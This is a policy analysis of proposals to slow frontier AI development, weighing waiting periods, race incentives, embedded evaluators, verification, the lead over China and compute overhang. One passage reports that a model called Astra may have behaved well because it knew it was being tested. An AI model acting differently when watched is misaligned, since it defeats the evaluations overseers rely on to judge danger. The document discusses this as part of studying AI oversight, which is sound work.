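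Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January, put off the full use of one frontier model inside the company, and paused the general release of new ones. It will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to join them.

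The repairs partly answer Amodei's earlier question about what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023. But it is unclear from the count of 18,000 how many of the problems were serious, or whether the company could have fixed them without delaying anything.

The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks a year and worked at double speed for the other 46, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old speed. The actual six-week delay held up only the pretraining of one model.

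Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis described the last as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

These releases do not prove that Google sped up its training, because one research effort can produce several versions of a model, and some of the work was probably finished before September. Hassabis had endorsed a direction but had not promised to stop. Still, a customer who wanted a newer model in November could get one from Google while Anthropic held back its next models.

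### How much a waiting period would slow development

Amodei compares his proposed wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The wait's effect would depend on how long a company takes to build each generation of models and how much of that work it could do while waiting.

A company that needs 120 days to build each generation would produce about three a year. If all work on the next generation stopped during a 60-day wait, each one would take 180 days and the company would produce about two a year. With a 90-day wait, it would produce about 1.7.

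In practice the work would overlap with the wait, because staff and older models could prepare data and computers. If they could do the first 60 days of work, half the total, without the new model, a 60-day wait would cause no delay and a 90-day wait would add only 30 days.

A wait would matter more if AI made research much faster. The lower half of this table assumes that AI has cut the work on each generation to 30 days.

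| Generations a year | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days' work, no overlap | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 120 days' work, half overlaps | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days' work, no overlap | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 30 days' work, half overlaps | 12.2 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

With overlap, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes no difference at either speed. A 60-day wait limits the number of generations to about six a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, however fast the research becomes.

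Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks these waits are too short. Nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", he said, according to Common Dreams. On the figures above, he is right that progress could accelerate, from three generations a year to almost five with a 60-day wait, but without a wait it could reach 12.

The wait has other gaps. It limits how soon one model can help build the next, but not how much stronger the next one is. A company could also develop two families of models side by side and release twice as many. If the wait begins when training ends, as Anthropic's does, a law would also have to prevent companies from using a nearly finished model for research before then.

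### The incentive to defect

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below show how much one company values each outcome, and its rival sees the choice the same way.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma: racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed.

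AI companies have good reasons to see their situation like this. Rodriguez points out that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the example of Boeing, which was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max, with fatal results.

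A law could change the payoffs by fining companies that race. With a fine of 2, a company would get 2 by racing against a slow rival and −1 by racing against a fast one, so slowing would be better in both cases. However, companies will discount the fine if they expect to avoid detection. Before any fine, racing gains a company 1 whatever its rival does, so a fine of 2 works only if the chance of detection is above 50%. A fine of 10 would work with any chance above 10%.

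The companies might not need a fine if their leaders believe what they say about the danger. An executive who thinks that racing could end in catastrophe might value winning the race at 2 instead of 4. The executive's company would then do best to slow down if its rival slows, but still to race if its rival races. It should therefore slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Evaluators inside the rival's offices could help reassure the company that the rival is slowing, which it needs more than the threat of a fine.

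The events of 2026 fit this second version a little better. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work without a promise from anyone else, which companies in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do. But their delays were short, and both companies had other reasons for caution, such as avoiding another break-in. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave on their own.

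Companies also deal with each other repeatedly. Under the payoffs in the table, a company that breaks an agreement gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in every later round if its rival starts racing too. This gives it a good reason to keep the agreement, unless a single round of racing would give it a permanent lead. Recursive self-improvement makes such a lead more likely, since the company with the best model would also have the best help in building the next one. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if companies made it before AI could do most of the research.

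### Checking that others have slowed down

To check companies in democratic countries, Amodei relies mainly on embedded evaluators. He compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, he says the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

The first attempts have been less thorough than promised. On thezvi, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but thinks neither has given them full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company determined to satisfy the law's wording but ignore its purpose.

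Agreements between countries are much harder to check. The New Indian Express compares them to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's own precedent is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. Countries can count missiles by satellite, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

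This is a serious objection to an international speed limit on self-improvement. It is a weaker objection to a limit on chips, because inspectors could count them, although someone would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, so that governments that distrust each other could make a deal later. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks. If pacing became necessary, they would set danger thresholds for automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safer research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

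Any rule with danger thresholds also requires somebody to measure the danger, which is difficult. Tests reveal less when a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, as Astra may have done. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in future, so judging models one by one is bound to fail. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Their objection applies more to Amodei's second and fifth principles than to his waiting period, which an inspector could verify by checking dates in the company's records.

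### The lead over China and open-weight models

Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the American companies could delay their own progress only by the length of their lead before losing it. At half speed, for example, they would lose six months of progress each year, so a nine-month lead would be gone after 18 months.

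But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make AI safer, and by his own estimate, the United States could hardly gain that much time alone. He wants to lengthen its lead by stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and tighter rules against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

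The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe on the trailing side ends this scenario, but a shortage of chips does not. In the model, agreement also gets harder as the prize for winning grows, so statements like Trump's and Bessent's make a deal less likely.

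If the model is right, showing Chinese officials evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could achieve more than export controls. The United States could do both, and controls might gain time even if they did not change anyone's mind. But officials who see the controls as a plan to keep China behind may also distrust the evidence.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and he doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further if they caught up. Companies that have relied on distillation would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Nobody can be sure of this, and the argument that pacing would give China the lead is strong as long as China has promised nothing.

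Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a separate difficulty. Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Nobody can impose a waiting period on everyone who has downloaded a model. By the end of a 90-day wait, other developers might be able to download a model about as good as the one being held back.

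People who download open weights would still need enough chips to train a successor, which few groups have. Open weights therefore undermine controls on misuse more than they undermine controls on the largest training runs.

### Overhang

A slowdown could hold for its full term and still end in a sudden jump. Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result. Together, these changes increase effective computing power fourfold each year. If governments then ban larger training runs for two years, the size of the jump after the ban depends on what else they restrict.

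| During the two-year pause | Growth from chips | Growth from methods | Possible jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply and research continue | 4-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| Chip supply stays fixed | none | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Chip supply stays fixed and methods improve half as fast | none | 2-fold | 2-fold |

In the first case, the pause would delay stronger models for two years, but the first one afterwards could be as strong as if there had been no pause.

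Limiting chips reduces the jump considerably, but it conflicts with the aim of a long AI summer, since people also need chips to use existing AI. One of the AI Futures Project's options is for a government to make companies use all their chips for customers instead, but the companies could switch those chips to training as soon as the pause ended. Slowing the improvement of methods is even harder, because researchers can test many ideas in small experiments that no inspector would notice.

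Limits on growth avoid some of these problems. If developers were allowed to double their effective computing power once a year, it would grow fourfold in two years and leave a fourfold overhang instead of a 16-fold one. A government could also limit growth after a pause. If it allowed one doubling every six months, developers would take two years to make the 16-fold increase and would have time to test models between doublings.

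Short delays create little overhang. Training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a six-week delay leaves room for a run about 20% larger (5^(6/52) ≈ 1.2), and a 90-day delay leaves room for one about 49% larger. The danger is much greater for a pause that lasts years and has no plan for how development should resume.

### Whom pacing would benefit

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can pay for compliance and influence standards more easily than new competitors can. Freedom Bunker paraphrased Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, as saying that the leading companies would write the rules and "close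 the club behind them". He also complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

The argument about costs is weaker for rules that apply only to frontier models. A start-up that makes videos would have no frontier training run to assess, and for a company trying to reach the frontier, an assessment would cost little compared with its chips. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss. A government that can block training could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, so a law would need clear grounds for blocking a model and a way to appeal.

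Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) suggests that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. A law could address this by licensing only evaluators without such ties.

The Blaze also points out that Amodei was OpenAI's research director when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, a model that now looks primitive. That is a fair reason to demand evidence for new warnings, but the Hugging Face break-in is better evidence than anyone had then.

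Anthropic's lobbying gives more cause for doubt, though it is evidence against the usual charge that the company wants strict rules to keep out competitors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, liked much of Amodei's November essay, but he says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That bill would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. Bullock thinks Anthropic wants to pursue recursive self-improvement with as little oversight as possible.

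Bullock proposes that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Such a bill may soon have a better chance in Congress. AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.
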